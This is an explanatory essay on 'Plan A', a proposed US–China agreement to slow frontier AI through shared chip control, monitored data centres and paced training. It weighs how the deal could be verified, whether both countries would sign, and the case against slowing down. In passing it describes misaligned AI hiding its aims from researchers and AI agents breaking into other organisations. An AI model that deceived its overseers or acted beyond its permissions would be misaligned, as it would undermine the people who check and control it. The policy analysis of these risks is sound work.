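In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains the four principles of Plan A, which he and his co-authors recommend. The first is to buy time by banning rapid, automated AI research. The second is that companies would publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could look for dangerous methods or secret loyalties. This would also help with the third, which is to let companies in several countries catch up so that no one has a monopoly. The fourth is that both sides would lose the computing power they had added since signing the deal if it collapsed.

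Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* summarises a scenario that Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, helped write. In it, America and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can inspect. In the early 2030s, companies train more capable AI, up to a limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the best human experts. They keep these systems confined and closely watched, and set huge numbers of them to work on alignment.

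Around 2040, if people are very confident that the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards in the scenario, but Alexander says that timing was for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI thinks it needs that long.

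The scenario still has rapid change during the decade of delay. The economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments eventually limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The rest live well on a citizens' dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

Kokotajlo wants the extra years because he thinks alignment will take far longer than a few months. A clever misaligned AI could hide its aims, so researchers can't simply test for the problem, fix it and test again. They may have to start over with a different design several times. He doubts that people alone could finish in ten years, but thinks they might need only a few years with the help of a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed.

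He and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if they do, he gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not on the present course. If we take that to mean a 55% risk, such a deal would cut the risk by 40 percentage points. A 10% chance of a deal therefore lowers the overall risk by only four points, but raising that chance to 20% would lower it by another four.

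### Could one side cheat?

America and China don't trust each other, so each would need to see that the other was keeping its promises. Most proposals would check this by tracking chips. An advisory brief for the UN (2025) explains that advanced AI needs enormous computing power, and that large data centres are much easier to monitor than data or algorithms. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the buildings. Chips that report their own location would require fewer visits, but the technology is more complicated.

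Plan A has two kinds of data centre because knowing where chips are doesn't show how they are being used. One kind runs models that answer customers' questions, which stay private. The connections between its chips are slow, which makes training a large model very inefficient. The other kind is for research and training, and publishes its activity. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

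The AI Futures Project thinks the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips from customer records and the power that data centres use. The question is what a government could do with the 1.5% it managed to hide. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times the computing power makes AI research three times as fast. If $C$ is computing power, that means

$$\text{speed of research}\propto C^{0.48}$$

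A secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would then work at about a seventh of the speed of a project with all of them. If the full stock could produce a takeoff in a year, the secret project would need about seven years. The AI Futures Project's own calculation gives more than a decade.

This safety margin depends on finding the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the central estimate, smuggled chips provide about a third of China's total computing power. If China kept half of a stock this size hidden, the seven years would shrink to a little over two. But old chips matter less as new ones arrive. If the smuggling stopped and China's total tripled every year until the end of 2029,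 the same 660,000 would be only about 0.4% of it. How well governments track chips over the next few years could therefore determine whether a later deal is safe.

A deal also becomes more dangerous to break the longer it lasts. By Kokotajlo's rule, if the world had 100 times as much computing power when an agreement collapsed, a takeoff that would once have taken a year could take about six weeks. This is why he wants each side to be able to destroy the other's new chips. They could build in remote shutdown switches, or put new data centres where an attack would be less likely to start a world war, such as Mongolia for America's and Canada for China's.

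Controlling chips may not be enough. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, and that Plan A would have them publish it. He would rather make it a crime to spread such discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader noted that if officials from both countries shared such an algorithm in secret, either government could run it without the other's knowledge.

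Someone at Lightcone, an organisation that helped with the project, suggested avoiding part of this problem by restricting chips far more tightly and letting algorithms improve. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. The AI Futures Project replied that the idea was one of about five that could compete with its own. Tighter chip limits would also leave much less hardware available to anyone who broke the deal.

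### Would both sides sign?

Friedman makes a different objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Even if inspectors could catch every violation, the two countries would still have to agree on who stays ahead. Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as an attempt to hold China back.

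Kokotajlo accepts that sharing algorithms is a serious concession. In return, he says, America would lock in its advantage in computing power, and negotiators could adjust the terms. That leaves room to bargain, though the two governments might still find no deal they both accept. His strongest point is that losing the race could be worse than sharing the lead, particularly for China. To agree, American leaders would need to fear losing control of AI, or of each other, more than they fear China catching up.

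Some readers thought American politics would take an entirely different course. One suggested that a president might nationalise AI companies if voters came to fear them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that others objected to the surveillance and spoke of a "global panopticon". This complaint seems weaker, because only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, governments already restrict their sale, and customers' conversations would remain private.

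Timing is a bigger difficulty, because the president in the scenario chooses a plan in 2028 or 2029 and the monitoring equipment takes a year or two to develop. That may be too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expect. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which players act as governments and companies. In these games, America and China quite often agree to switch AI off, but usually after a superintelligence has gone rogue.

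Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He would start with American rules and then invite China to match them. One of his suggestions, which could begin without a treaty, is to require companies to use at least 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving at most 20% for research. By his own rule for estimating such slowdowns, a company that had been using half of its chips for research would slow down by only about a third, so the requirement would gain months rather than a decade.

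### What has been tried

Shortly after *AI 2040* came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate with one another on it. He was encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the idea.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, but neither company could achieve the other two alone.

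OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after their AI agents broke into other organisations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt in August to some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until August 28. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably followed instructions about what it was allowed to do.

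The companies probably gave something up by making these decisions, but the pauses were short and each company decided for itself when to resume. Such pauses are closer to Plan C than to Plan A.

The American government has refused to slow AI. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" it. He and the heads of six technology companies then signed a non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. America and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, but they have not agreed to limit development.

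Kokotajlo thinks such positions can change quickly. He points out that the Trump administration opposed almost all AI regulation, then ordered a halt to the deployment of a Claude model because it feared that users could get round the model's safeguards. But that order restricted only one product, and a government that will block a release may still want its companies to race.

### The case against slowing down

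Alexander supports Plan A but wants a delay of one or two decades instead of a century, for two reasons. The first is that delaying advanced AI also delays its benefits, such as the cures it might find or the protection it might give against war and engineered pandemics. He calls preventing technological progress one of the worst bets in history. The second is that agreements break down. America and Russia kept their nuclear arms treaties going for decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

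Competition with China is the more common argument. Anthropic, in a policy post on American leadership, expects transformative AI by 2028 and argues for tight controls on chip exports to keep America ahead. IFP, a think tank, recommends extending the American lead partly because it would give the government more time and leverage to deal with the risks of automated AI research. On this view, a country can act cautiously only if it is well ahead.

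The larger a country's lead in AI, the longer it can slow down for safety before a rival catches up. The best Chinese models are about seven months behind America's, so America could slow down by at most about seven months in total. That might be enough if alignment takes only a few months. Kokotajlo thinks it will probably take more than a year, even with help from expert AI, so in his view a lead of this size can't replace a deal.

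The gap might not close as fast as this suggests. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress, so slowing America would slow China too. Anthropic's own account partly supports him, since it attributes China's closeness to its talent, to loopholes in the chip controls and to large-scale copying of what American models can do. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would soon have nothing better to copy. But they would still have their own researchers, so an American pause lasting years would be much riskier than one lasting months.

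### Preparing for more than one speed

Some organisations plan for several possible futures instead of choosing one. For example, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out a range of scenarios for policymakers. The office developed its first set in 2023 but didn't publish it until April 2025, at least 15 months later. A delay that long would take up most of a two-year timeline.

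CFG, a European think tank, divides its five scenarios by two questions, one of which is whether automated AI research makes AI's abilities grow rapidly. Partnership on AI brought 46 people from AI companies, trade unions and other organisations to Washington in July 2026 to consider two very different futures. The group then looked for steps worth taking that year whichever future came about.

That method favours measures that nobody will regret, but it can leave out those that matter only if AI progresses fast, such as having an agreement ready for leaders to sign. It could still favour developing equipment to monitor data centres, which would cost little compared with what companies spend on chips. A government that waited until it was certain of fast progress would probably start developing the equipment a year or two too late.
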